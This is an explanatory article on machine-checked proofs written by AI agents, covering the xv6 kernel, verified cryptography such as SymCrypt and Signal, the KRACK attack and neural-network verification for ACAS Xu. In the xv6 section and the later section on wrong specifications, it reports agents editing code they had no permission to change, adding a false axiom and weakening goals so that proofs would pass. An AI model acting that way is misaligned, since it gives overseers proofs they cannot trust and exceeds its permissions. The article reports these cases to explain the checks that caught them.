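|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | the invariant |
| Core 1 swaps in 1 and gets 0 | 1 | core 1 |
| Core 2 swaps in 1 and gets 1 | 1 | core 1 |
| Core 1 adds 1 to `count` | 1 | core 1 |
| Core 1 stores 0 in the lock word | 0 | the invariant |
| Core 2 swaps in 1 and gets 0 | 1 | core 2 |

When a swap returns 0, the left half of the invariant was true before the swap, so the invariant owned `count`. The lock word is now 1, which makes the right half true without `count`, so the core can keep `count`. When a swap returns 1, the right half was true and still is, so the core gets nothing and tries again. To release the lock, the core has to make the left half true, which requires giving `count` back.

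A general theorem then combines the separate proofs into one that covers every interleaving. The logic comes from Iris, a Rocq library that Grove also uses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich extended it to processors, interrupts and devices.

Tracking ownership in the proofs exposes real errors. Two parts of xv6 sent bytes to the serial port, one for user programs and one for the kernel's own messages. Each checked that the port's buffer had room before sending, but they did not coordinate, so both could find room for one last byte and together overflow the buffer. Each part had a valid proof in which it owned the buffer, but the two proofs could not be combined because the buffer can't have two owners.

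Hoare triples describe code that finishes, but a processor runs until someone switches it off, and an interrupt may divert it after any instruction. The statements in the xv6 proof therefore have the form "from this state, the processor can safely run forever". The proof about acquiring a lock assumes that the processor can safely continue at the return address with access to `count`, and the proof of the calling function has to establish that.

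The lock example also assumes that all cores see changes to memory in the same order. Real cores hold their writes in a buffer for a while, so another core may still read an old value. The full proof models memory as a log of all writes, and each core has a position in the log. A core may read the value from any point at or after its position, though it always sees its own writes. The proof must show that when a core acquires a lock, it has moved far enough along the log to see everything the previous holder wrote.

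### A proof about the machine code

The theorem is about the 8,725 instructions in the kernel file that the build produces, not the C source code. The instructions run on a model of a RISC-V processor written in Sail, a language for describing processors. RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V standard, has adopted this model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of memory, devices and power failures.

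This removes the compiler, the assembler and the linker from the trusted computing base, and the proof needs no definition of C. The proof must also justify whatever the compiler did. For example, xv6 keeps its processes in an array of 360-byte entries, and finds an entry's index by dividing its distance from the start by 360. Division is slow, so GCC shifts the bits to divide by 8, then multiplies by the number that gives 1 when multiplied by 45 in 64-bit arithmetic.

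With 8-bit numbers, the same trick uses 165, because 45 × 165 = 7,425, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 256. To divide 90 by 45, the processor computes 90 × 165 = 14,850 and keeps the remainder, which is 2. This works only for exact multiples of 45, so the proof has to show that the distance is always a multiple of 360.

The paper's other reason for working at this level is that a kernel has to set up hardware that C doesn't describe. RISC-V processors may keep recent instructions in a cache that doesn't update when memory changes. When xv6 loaded a program into memory that had held another, a core could keep running the old program's instructions. xv6 lacked the instruction that prevents this. Its developers had tested it only on QEMU, a program that imitates a whole computer. In the paper's tests, stale instructions appeared on a physical board but not on QEMU, so further testing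 on QEMU would probably not have found the bug.

The disadvantage is that even a small change to the source code moves addresses throughout the kernel and breaks many proofs. The researchers updated to a new version of xv6 on 26 occasions. For the 25 updates they could measure, the median was 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the longest took 12.2 hours. Most of the repairs were mechanical, but people would probably not have agreed to make them after every compilation.

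### What the people did and what the agents did

The project took 102 days from the first idea to the finished theorem. The Rocq files total about 1.6 million lines. Tools generated about 330,000 of them, and agents running in Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the rest, about 190 lines for each line of the kernel. The two authors typed 6,058 prompts, which together are about three times as long as the paper. The median prompt was 13 words long, and many were simply requests to prove the next function.

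The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, or under 50 cents per line of kernel, compared with $362 per line for seL4 and its proof. But the lower figure excludes rented computers and the authors' time. Even if both authors worked every day, they spent about seven person-months, compared with eleven person-years for the work specific to seL4's proof. The comparison still favours the agents somewhat, because the project started with Iris, the Sail model and two researchers who had worked on verified file systems for years.

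The researchers' main contribution was to choose the abstractions. The agents at first described every file operation in terms of bytes in disk blocks, and the specifications grew so long that the proofs stalled. The researchers made them define files, directories and a file system tree, and the agents could then finish the proofs. The agents were also poor at deciding which lock should own which data. Once a function had a clear specification and clear ownership, they were good at proving it correct.

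When the goal was vague, an agent could spend days adding lemmas without getting closer. The researchers would then discard its work and start again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the proof needed three attempts. One of the hardest parts was the disk buffers under the realistic memory model. After an agent had failed at it for two days, the researchers had two other agents review its design. About ten rounds of criticism over a few hours produced a new design, which the first agent proved correct in about two hours.

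Some agents took shortcuts. When xv6 creates a file, it picks a free *inode*, the record on disk that describes a file, and the proof must show that nothing else is using it. The agent couldn't prove this. In one attempt it changed xv6's code, which the authors noticed because it had no permission to alter the official copy. In another it added the missing fact as an axiom. An automatic report that lists every axiom behind the main theorem revealed this. The fact was in truth false, because of a bug in how xv6 deleted files:

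1. Process A deletes a file and marks its inode as free on disk, but the kernel still counts A as a user of the inode.
2. Process B creates a file and gets the same inode, which now has two users.
3. B deletes its file. Only the last user frees an inode, and A still counts as one, so B leaves it alone.
4. The kernel stops counting A as a user. A's code has already passed the point where it frees the inode.

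The inode then belongs to no file, but xv6 can't reuse it until the next restart. In the KSOS project, false axioms led the prover to accept formulas it should have rejected. In the xv6 project, the authors could see which axioms the theorem used, so an attempt to add a false axiom pointed them to a real bug.

Another problem, harder to detect, was that late in the project the theorem about surviving crashes still assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it guaranteed nothing about saved files. An agent had recorded this in design notes, but the authors hadn't read them in full and learned of it only when they asked whether all the subprojects were finished. A proof checker can't catch this kind of mistake, so people have to read the theorem's final statement. The console theorem's statement depends on 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions and about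 21,000 lines of the Sail model, which is a small part of 1.6 million lines but still a lot to read carefully.

### Bugs and assumptions

The proof uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, a large number for a short program that students have studied for years. Ten were in the kernel and one was in `grep`, which silently ignored the rest of its input after a very long line. One of the kernel bugs broke no invariant. If a program asked the kernel to kill process 0, which doesn't exist, the kernel marked an unused slot, and some later process died as soon as it started. Writing the specification exposed this bug, because an accurate description of the behaviour was so strange.

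The work also revealed an error in the Sail model. A *page table* lists which memory a program may use, and the processor marks each entry it uses. In the model, the processor wrote the whole entry back without checking whether another core had just deleted it, which could restore access to memory the kernel had taken away. The model's developers agreed that this was a fault. An agent later translated the whole project from Rocq to Lean and found that the tool that converts the Sail model to Lean mishandled "and" and "or".

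The researchers used 77 small programs to compare their model of the computer with a RISC-V board, QEMU and a simulation of another processor, and found 35 discrepancies. Their model of the disk handled requests in order, but QEMU's disk could reorder them. Their first model of memory gave all cores the same view, which QEMU did not. They corrected both models and revised the proofs. Without these corrections, the theorem would not have applied to machines that behave as QEMU does.

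Several limits remain:

- The theorem doesn't cover liveness, although the proof makes the kernel take its spinlocks in a fixed order, which in practice prevents them from blocking each other.
- It doesn't rule out that one program learns another's secrets, which seL4's confidentiality proof does for the channels in its model.
- The memory model allows delayed writes and reordered reads. The RISC-V standard also lets processors reorder writes, so the theorem may not apply to every RISC-V chip.
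- The modelled devices are two serial ports, a disk and the controller that delivers interrupts. There is no network card, so the proof doesn't cover a kernel that receives packets from strangers.
- The kernel can still halt when it runs out of certain resources, such as space in memory for inodes.

Linux has thousands of times as much code as xv6, so this project can't show how the effort needed for a machine-written proof grows with the size of the code. It does weaken two of the explanations for why Linux has no proof, which are that its cores share memory and that its code keeps changing. The agents handled shared memory in a kernel that nobody had simplified for them, and they repaired the proof after each change, usually in less than an hour.

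### Other agents, and who judged their work

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) tested how well a general coding agent writes proofs when people have already written the statements. The researchers gave Claude Code one lemma at a time and allowed up to thirty attempts. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core parts of Iris and all 217 in a proof about Rust's standard libraries. It also proved all 318 theorems in reglang, a library about regular languages, of which earlier provers had proved about one in eight. On other benchmarks, earlier systems had proved 12% to 48% of the theorems, mostly by having the model follow a fixed strategy for building each proof.

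The proof assistant's kernel checked every proof. A program around the agent also rejected unfinished proofs, new axioms and altered statements, which would have blocked one of the shortcuts in the xv6 project. The perfect score may overstate the agent's ability, because the existing proofs are public and the model may have seen them in training. The agent also proved 72 lemmas not yet moved from Rocq to Lean, but even those had Rocq proofs it could have learned from. People had also spent a decade choosing Iris's definitions and lemmas, work of a kind that agents did badly on xv6.

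Lean Squad also leaves the choice of what to prove to the agents. In *Lean Squad*, a notice from GitHub's research group, Syme (2026) reports that the agents study a codebase, write specifications and prove theorems in Lean with almost no human involvement. On three real codebases, they produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in the software that flies a drone. Lean checked the proofs, but nothing comparable checked the specifications. Because an agent can prove a thousand trivial facts, the number of theorems is a poor measure of how much of the software is correct. The bugs are better evidence that some of the specifications were useful.

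*FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model, rather than a proof checker, to reason about code. The model writes a precondition and a postcondition in ordinary English for each function. It then works through the code using Hoare-style reasoning, stating in English what is true after each small block. If the result doesn't match the postcondition, FM-Agent flags a possible bug and tries to write a test that triggers it. The system reports only test-confirmed bugs to developers.

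The model derives each specification largely from how other functions use the code, because a specification derived from the code itself could repeat its mistakes. In a C compiler that Claude had written, one function checked whether a word was a C keyword. To save time, it first rejected every word that didn't begin with one of 16 characters, so it missed `nullptr`. A specification based on the function's own code repeated the mistake, but one based on its callers required the function to recognise all keywords, which exposed the bug.

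FM-Agent found 522 new bugs in systems of up to 143,000 lines, far larger than xv6, and took at most two days per system. A running program confirmed the bugs, so these findings don't depend on trusting the model. The absence of a bug report is much weaker evidence, because it relies on the model's reasoning. In a preliminary test, the model correctly predicted the output of small functions in 438 of 444 cases, or 98.6%. If errors were independent, all the predictions in a chain of 50 would be right only about half the time. FM-Agent also handles only sequential code, so it would not have checked for the race between two processes that lost xv6's inodes.

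Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSFOUNDRY*, built more but with weaker assurance that the code was correct. Their agents wrote a complete operating system from about 8,000 lines of structured specification, including rules for locking. The system started up and passed all 70 of its functional tests. Only tests and other agents checked whether the code met the specification, and the developers do not claim a proof.

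## Cryptographic code, from HTTPS to Signal

OSFOUNDRY's developers had to write 8,000 lines of specification before their agents could start. For cryptographic code, standards bodies have usually written most of the specification already. They publish exact descriptions of each algorithm, because two companies' products can exchange encrypted data only if both compute the same thing.

The code is also small and rarely has to change. The *hash function* SHA-3, for example, was standardized in 2015. It turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) specifies in 140 lines of Lean what Microsoft's 1,741 lines of Rust for SHA-3 should compute. Linux, by comparison, changes every day and has no complete specification.

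Testing is unusually weak for this kind of code. Many cryptographic programs calculate with numbers of 70 digits or more, which they store in several pieces. A mistake in carrying from one piece to the next may affect only one input in 2^64. Random tests would almost never hit such an input, but an attacker may be able to find one. For these reasons, verified cryptography reached ordinary users years before AI agents could write proofs.

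### Project Everest

In 2016 researchers at Microsoft, INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University started Project Everest to build a verified replacement for the software behind HTTPS, the protocol for secure websites. HTTPS relies on TLS, which lets a browser and a server agree on a key, checks the server's identity and encrypts what they exchange. The researchers wanted to prove all of the replacement software correct, from the algorithms to the code that reads incoming messages. They worked in F*, a programming language whose verifier passes most of the proof work to an SMT solver, and translated the verified code into C or assembly that existing programs could use.

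Two of the components came into wide use. One, HACL*, is a library of cryptographic algorithms proved to be memory-safe and to match the standards. The proofs also show that the source code never branches on a secret or uses one to choose a memory address, which guards against the cache attack described for seL4. Firefox began using HACL* in 2017, and Python and the private-network software WireGuard later adopted parts of it.

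EverParse takes a description of a message format and generates code that checks whether a message fits it. The proofs show that this code never reads outside the message, so it would have rejected the false length in a Heartbleed attack. They also show that it reads each byte at most once, which matters when the sender shares the memory and could change a length after the check. Hyper-V, which runs the virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, uses code generated by EverParse to check network messages from those machines.

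The complete HTTPS stack never reached users. The project's TLS program, miTLS, could communicate with other implementations, but the team proved only parts of the newest version, and no major browser adopted it. A cryptographic algorithm is much easier to replace than TLS because it takes a key and a message and returns a result, while TLS code has to handle certificates, old protocol versions and the behavior of the program that uses it.

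Even the algorithms met some resistance. Ho and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Everest, write that engineers distrusted generated code and worried that they could not maintain it. Companies that adopted Everest's combined library often kept their own unverified code for choosing which version of an algorithm to run on each processor.

### KRACK, an attack on a proved protocol

A published standard can itself contain a mistake. In October 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published KRACK, an attack on WPA2, the protocol that protected nearly all Wi-Fi networks. Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford had proved in 2005 that WPA2's handshake keeps the key secret and gives both sides the same key.

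The handshake has four messages. A device installs the key when it receives the third and then sends the fourth. If the fourth gets lost, the access point resends the third, and under the standard the device installs the same key again. Installing a key also resets the counter that numbers the packets. WPA2 encrypts each packet with a *keystream*, a series of bits computed from the key and the packet number. An attacker who blocks the fourth message therefore makes the device use the same keystream twice.

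In the encrypted packet, a bit is 1 where the message and the keystream differ:

| | First packet | Second packet |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 01000001 (the letter A) | 01001000 (the letter H) |
| Keystream | 10110100 | 10110100 |
| Encrypted | 11110101 | 11111100 |

An eavesdropper sees only the last row. The two encrypted packets differ in the fifth and eighth bits, so the messages differ in the same places. If the eavesdropper correctly guesses that the first message was A, flipping those two bits gives the second message, H. Network traffic contains a lot of predictable text, so such guesses are often easy.

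The 2005 theorem remained true, because the attacker never learns the key and both sides still agree on it. The model didn't describe when or how often a device installs the key. The missing property is the invariant that the same key and packet number never encrypt two different packets. Device makers restored it by making devices install each key only once.

A proof that a program followed the standard would not have helped here. Windows and iOS escaped this form of the attack because they departed from the standard by ignoring a repeated third message.

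Reusing a packet number remains a common fault. Symbolic Software (2026), a security firm, said in February that it had found such a flaw in hpke-rs, an encryption library that some of Signal's code depends on. The firm says the library's makers later adopted its fixes. It was in a public dispute with the makers, who also produce verified code, so this is one side's account.

### SymCrypt

Microsoft is gradually moving SymCrypt, the cryptographic library of Windows and Azure, from C to Rust. Everest had generated code for engineers to adopt. Ho and colleagues instead prove theorems about the Rust code that SymCrypt's engineers write. A tool called Aeneas translates this code into Lean functions without pointers, which is possible because Rust's compiler doesn't let one part of a program change data while another part is using it. Agents then prove that the Lean functions compute what the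 standard requires.

A simplified piece of ML-KEM shows what such a proof involves. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a key in a way that should resist quantum computers, and it constantly needs the remainder of a number x after division by 3,329. Division is slow, so the code multiplies and drops the last 32 bits, which divides by 2^32 and rounds down:

```
quotient := (x * 1290168) >> 32
x := x - quotient * 3329
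```

For x = 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the result is 1,671, which is right. The theorem covers every x below 2 × 3,329. The proof uses the fact that 1,290,168 × 3,329 = 2^32 + 1,976. Before rounding, the quotient is therefore

(x / 3,329) × (1 + 1,976 / 2^32)

This is too large by less than a millionth. But x / 3,329 is either a whole number or at least 1/3,329 below the next whole number, so rounding down removes the error. The quotient times 3,329 is then at most x, so the subtraction can't go below zero. Lean's automation proves this from two lines of instructions.

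The proofs exposed a more dangerous mistake in a Rust version of FrodoKEM, another method of agreeing on a key. One function compares two arrays of 16-bit numbers and should return 255 if they are equal and 0 if not. It avoids an `if` because the time a branch takes could reveal a secret. It first computes `diff`, which is 0 for equal arrays and otherwise between 1 and 65,535. Then it subtracts 1 from `diff` in 32-bit arithmetic, drops the last 8 bits of the result and keeps the next 8.

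For `diff` = 0, the subtraction wraps around to 2^32 − 1 and the function correctly returns 255. For `diff` = 768, the function computes 767, drops 8 bits and returns 2, which is neither of the permitted answers. The program could therefore return a value that depended on a secret even when the comparison had failed. Dropping 16 bits instead of 8 fixes the bug.

Two other findings are weaker evidence that proof is better than testing. In SymCrypt's SHA-3 code, asking for output in several portions could produce a few wrong bytes. The agent couldn't complete the proof and wrote a bug report with a one-line fix, but SymCrypt's engineers had also found the bug by comparing implementations. The proof also revealed a wrong bound in an ML-KEM assertion, which an outside audit had found as well.

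Termination of ML-KEM needed a less routine argument. To fill an array with 256 numbers below 3,329, the program takes 12-bit numbers from a stream of pseudo-random bits and discards those that are too large. Nothing obvious prevents the stream from containing unsuitable numbers forever. The proof, which formalises an argument by Barbosa and Schwabe, goes as follows:

1. The stream comes from applying a function called Keccak again and again to a state of 1,600 bits.
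2. Keccak is a permutation, meaning that no two states lead to the same next state. There are finitely many states, so the sequence must eventually return to its starting state.
3. The starting state contains 43 groups of three zero bytes, and each group gives two zeros, which are always acceptable.
4. Each full cycle therefore supplies at least 86 numbers, and three cycles fill the array.

A cycle could take longer than the age of the universe, so this has no practical use as a time limit. But it removes the condition "if the program finishes" from the other theorems. An agent wrote this 1,400-line proof in less than an hour.

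The project covers 16,680 lines of Rust with 237,160 lines of Lean, of which Aeneas generated about 30,000. The core specifications take up only 2,827 lines. Proving one part of ML-KEM had originally taken about six months. By September 2026, an agent could specify, write and prove an additional algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. Ho and colleagues estimate a cost of a few dollars per line of Rust. At three dollars a line, the whole project would cost about $50,000, not counting the years spent building the tools.

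Users still have to trust the Rust compiler, Aeneas and the descriptions of special processor instructions. The proofs also don't cover timing leaks, so SymCrypt's developers test the compiled code for them. Amazon Web Services (2026) rules out some timing leaks in its own hand-written assembly code, with 36 proofs for ML-KEM and 27 for ML-DSA, a method of signing messages. For the surrounding C code, it proves only memory and type safety.

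According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, test versions of Windows use the verified code for SHA-3 and ML-KEM. Most of the other algorithms in the project are experimental.

### What Signal's protocol has to guarantee

SymCrypt's theorems show that the code computes ML-KEM correctly, but the privacy of a conversation also depends on how a program combines its algorithms, as KRACK demonstrated. The Signal messaging app is a natural candidate for a proof of privacy, because WhatsApp and Google Messages also use its protocol.

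A conversation starts with a handshake called PQXDH. Bob's phone leaves several public keys on a server, some of them signed, so that Alice can write to him while he is offline. Alice's phone checks the signatures and combines her keys with his by the *Diffie–Hellman* method, which lets each side compute the same secret from its own private key and the other's public key. A quantum computer could break this method, so the phones also mix in a secret from an algorithm like ML-KEM.

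After that, the keys keep changing. From the current key k₁, the phone computes a key for one message and a new key k₂, then deletes k₁. The computation is practically impossible to reverse, so someone who steals k₂ can't recover k₁ or read the earlier message. This property is called *forward secrecy*. But the thief could compute k₃ from k₂, so the phones also regularly exchange new public keys and mix in fresh secrets. This locks the thief out again unless they still have access to the phone, a property called *post-compromise security*. Signal calls its current scheme for changing keys the Triple Ratchet because it adds a quantum-resistant exchange to the older Double Ratchet.

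### Symbolic and computational proofs

Cryptographers prove such properties in two styles. A *symbolic* proof assumes that encryption cannot be broken without the key. Messages are expressions such as enc(m, k), meaning m encrypted with k, and the attacker controls the network but can transform expressions only by fixed rules. One rule allows anyone who has enc(m, k) and k to obtain m. If the attacker has recorded enc(m, k) and enc(k, j) and then steals j, applying the rule twice gives k and then m. Without j, no rule lets the attacker obtain k or m. The proof gives an invariant that describes everything the attacker could ever obtain and shows that m is not included.

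Symbolic proofs are good at finding attacks that combine messages in unexpected ways, but they miss anything the rules leave out. In the model above, enc(A, k) and enc(H, k) reveal nothing about how A and H differ, whereas the Wi-Fi packets did reveal such differences.

A *computational* proof works with actual strings of bits, probabilities and an attacker who may run any program that finishes in a reasonable time. It usually takes the form of a game. The attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them and guesses which it was. A blind guess is right half the time, and the attacker's *advantage* is how far their success rate exceeds that.

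The proof replaces the real components one by one with ideal ones, such as a computed key with a random key, until the attacker has nothing to go on. If an attacker could notice a replacement, that attacker could also break the component, which contradicts an assumption. Suppose that the chance of noticing any one replacement is at most 2^−100, and that a conversation of about a billion messages needs 2^31 replacements. The attacker's total advantage is then at most

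2^31 × 2^−100 = 2^−69

Braga's *PQXDH in Lean* formalises Signal's handshake in the computational style. One of its definitions is the usual assumption about Diffie–Hellman, that no efficient program can distinguish the shared secret from a random value after seeing both public keys. Computational proofs model real attackers more closely than symbolic ones do, but they are harder to write, and their guarantees depend on such assumptions being true.

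### AlphaProof Code

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind published machine-checked proofs of both kinds about a compiled program that uses libsignal, the library at the core of the Signal app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) calls them the first proofs to connect a protocol's security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Everest's researchers had already proved security properties of TLS code, but they had written that code for the purpose.

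The work had four parts:

1. People and language models together translated Signal's security goals into Lean. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts reviewed every specification.
2. Agents wrote definitions of how 64-bit Arm processors execute instructions, and of how memory, system calls and Linux processes behave.
3. Other agents, running on a Gemini model, wrote the proofs without human help. Lean's kernel accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification.
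4. Agents audited the result and flagged about 1% of the code base for people to examine more closely.

The proofs come to about 6.5 million lines, four times the size of the xv6 project. (The figure in the summary of the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), is "over three million".) According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, 5.3 million lines show that the machine code does what its specification describes, and 1.2 million concern the protocol itself. Together, the two parts extend the security theorems to the machine instructions, much as refinement does for seL4, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted.

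The computational proofs show that the handshake and the Triple Ratchet together provide confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security against attackers with ordinary computers. A symbolic proof shows that an attacker who records the handshake now and gets a quantum computer later still can't find the secret the two phones agreed on. This proof doesn't extend to impersonation, because Signal's handshake still relies on classical methods to establish who is at the other end.

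EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the researchers linked libsignal to a small command-line program and verified that program for conversations between two people. Several newspapers overstated this result by reporting that DeepMind had verified Signal. The proofs leave out key generation, so they would still hold if a phone chose predictable keys. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that the proof assumes the basic algorithms are correct. One of them could therefore still contain an error like the one in FrodoKEM, which is the kind of error the SymCrypt project works to rule out. The proof also doesn't cover group chats, the app's screens or WhatsApp's own software.

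To test their specifications, the researchers put two old bugs back into copies of the program. For each copy, the system proved that the program violated a symbolic security theorem. This is better evidence than a failure to find a proof, which could just mean that the agents weren't good enough. The results show that the specifications were strong enough to exclude these two bugs, but the researchers knew about both beforehand, and two is a small sample. No comparable test of the computational theorems has been reported.

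DeepMind says the project took four weeks. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, a summary of an Ars Technica report, notes that the company did not disclose the cost and that earlier verification work at Signal had made the analysis faster. The researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they verified, which is not surprising for software that cryptographers have examined for a decade.

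### Signal Shot and the companies selling proofs

Signal had already joined Signal Shot, a public project with a similar aim. Its partners are the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Beneficial AI Foundation, which the physicist Max Tegmark represents in the project. Before the launch in April, de Moura (2026) explained in *Why Lean?* that the plan was to translate Signal's Rust code with Aeneas and prove it correct in Lean, with AI doing much of the work. Tegmark's slides include a map of the functions in one library for elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Signal's Diffie–Hellman keys. The map shows the state of each proof so that volunteers can see what is left to do.

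Unlike DeepMind's proofs, Signal Shot's will depend on the Rust compiler and Aeneas. But a proof about source code applies to every processor the compiler supports, and it should need fewer repairs than a proof about machine code when the code changes. Agents updated xv6's machine-code proof quickly, but libsignal's proof is much larger, and DeepMind has not yet shown how much work it takes to maintain.

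Companies have also begun to sell proofs. In *Aleph prover*, Logical Intelligence advertises a perfect score on Verina, a test of proofs about programs, and more than 12,000 lines contributed to a library for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. These are the company's own figures, and benchmarks usually supply the statements to prove, but a customer's software doesn't come with them. Runtime Verification is more open about limits in *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*. Its experience is with ordinary Rust, and it recommends additional tools for code that switches off Rust's safety checks, such as parts of Signal's.

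### Who notices a wrong specification?

Klein considered the specification the main remaining risk of a machine-checked proof, even when people wrote all specifications by hand. If a language model drafts both the specification and the proof, one misunderstanding can affect both, and Lean will accept the result. A second model that reviews the draft may well make the same mistake.

The danger is greatest when a specification requires too little. An August post by Symbolic Software (2026) gives an example from Verifpal, its tool for symbolic proofs. In a model of Signal's older handshake, the line in which Alice checks Bob's signature ends with a question mark. Without it, the model computes the check but continues even if the check fails. Verifpal could then report an attack that the real program prevents, and someone would investigate. The opposite mistake, including a check in the model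 that is missing from the real program, is much harder to notice because the proof would succeed and nobody would have a reason to investigate.

DeepMind's method protects against that mistake, because its agents also had to prove that the machine code performs every check in the specification. The theorem itself can still be too weak. De Moura cites as a success an AI-written version of the compression library zlib, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. That theorem would also be true of two programs that left the file unchanged. Users also want the compressed file to be smaller and readable by other programs, and only the tests that the library passed cover those requirements.

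In Ho and colleagues' work, as in the xv6 project, models tried to "cheat" by making unsound assumptions or weakening goals. The team therefore did not let its agents edit specifications, axioms or the Rust code while working on proofs unless a person approved the change.

Mistakes in a proof's intermediate specifications matter less than mistakes in the top-level one. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that an agent wrote a false specification for an internal step, received a counterexample from the checker and corrected it. The agent couldn't change the program or the top-level specification, and a false intermediate specification would not have completed the proof connecting them. There is no higher specification to check the top-level one against, so people have to check it.

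Microsoft's researchers have several ways to make that easier. They write each specification to follow the published standard almost line by line, so that a cryptographer can read the two side by side. They run it on official examples with known answers, which would expose many misreadings, no matter who made them. They also prove facts about it, such as that decryption reverses encryption except with negligible probability. A web page shows SymCrypt's developers what each theorem assumes and guarantees, so they don't have to read Lean. This gives the specifications some of the critical readers that De Millo and his colleagues thought proofs about programs would never have.

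These safeguards work well for an algorithm like SHA-3, but less well for a statement like "a stolen phone doesn't expose last week's messages". No standards body publishes official examples for that, and experts have to judge whether the formal version assumes a powerful enough attacker. DeepMind's proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reader would need about 130 hours to read them. The agents' list of passages to examine saves time, but it may omit mistakes the agents didn't recognise.

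Chaudhuri and colleagues agree that this is now the main difficulty. Tom's Hardware quotes their conclusion that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and most of their effort went into specifications. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, from the cryptography company Succinct, also reports that writing the trusted definitions was harder than writing the proofs, partly because the model's Lean code worked but was hard to read.

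AI-drafted specifications are therefore most trustworthy where people can compare them with something the AI didn't write, such as a standard, a set of known answers or an old bug. Kohli and Chaudhuri hope to extend their method to software for medical devices and power grids. Some of that software also implements published standards, but much of what it should do is known only to the engineers who run it, and they would have to write it down before an agent could prove anything useful.

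## ACAS Xu: proofs about a small neural network

In all the systems so far, somebody decided how the code should do its job, but nobody does this for a neural network. Engineers choose a general form of calculation with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, and a training program adjusts the weights until the results fit a set of examples.

The outcome is easy to write down exactly. In a simple network, a list of numbers passes through several layers, and each layer turns its input v into

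ReLU(Wv + b)

Here W and b contain the weights, and ReLU(x) = max(0, x) replaces negative numbers with 0. Such a program has no pointers, no threads and no loops that might run forever.

A neural network is still hard to reason about because its weights don't show what any part is for. The echo server's loop had an invariant because its programmer meant i to count the bytes already copied, but nobody can say what the 17th number in a network's third layer is supposed to be. Without specifications for the parts, a proof has to handle the whole network at once. For many networks, people can't specify the whole either. For example, no formula describes which pictures show a cat.

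### Advice for two aircraft

Collision avoidance is a more promising case, because engineers can state some of what a network should do. ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, which together take up less than three megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of an early prototype.

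Each network takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction θ in which it lies, its heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. It computes a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. A separate network handles each combination of the previous advice and one of nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 weights.

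One of the properties says that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network doesn't answer "clear of conflict". As a formula, with feet, radians and seconds as units:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960
⟹ y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right)

At these speeds the aircraft are less than a second from meeting. Developers had tested collision avoidance in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice between the tested points.

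The property is much weaker than "the aircraft do not collide", because a network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy it. Proving that the advice prevents collisions would also require a model of how both aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left this for later work.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
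h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 − h2

Suppose we want to prove that y ≥ 0. The quickest method is to compute an interval for each number in turn. The sum x1 + x2 lies in [0, 2], so h1 does too. The difference x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1], so h2 lies in [0, 1]. So y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct, but they don't prove that y ≥ 0 because they include negative values.

The lower end, −1, cannot be reached because it would need h1 = 0 and h2 = 1 at the same time. h1 is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and h2 is 1 only when x1 is 1. Interval bounds miss this connection because they are calculated as if h1 and h2 varied independently.

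Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 restores it:

- If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = x1 − x2, so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which is at least 0.
- If x1 < x2, then h2 = 0, so y = x1 + x2, which is also at least 0.

Within each case the network is a linear formula, whose smallest value over a range is easy to find. Splitting on h1 was unnecessary because x1 + x2 is never negative.

### Up to 2^300 cases

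Each ReLU whose input could have either sign doubles the number of cases. With 300 ReLUs there can be up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many of these cases may be impossible, but a tool has to determine which ones.

Katz and colleagues also showed that it is *NP-complete* to decide whether any given network has an input that meets a given set of linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. One can easily check a proposed input by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a method that is fast on all such problems.

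Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "p or q or r" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + r))

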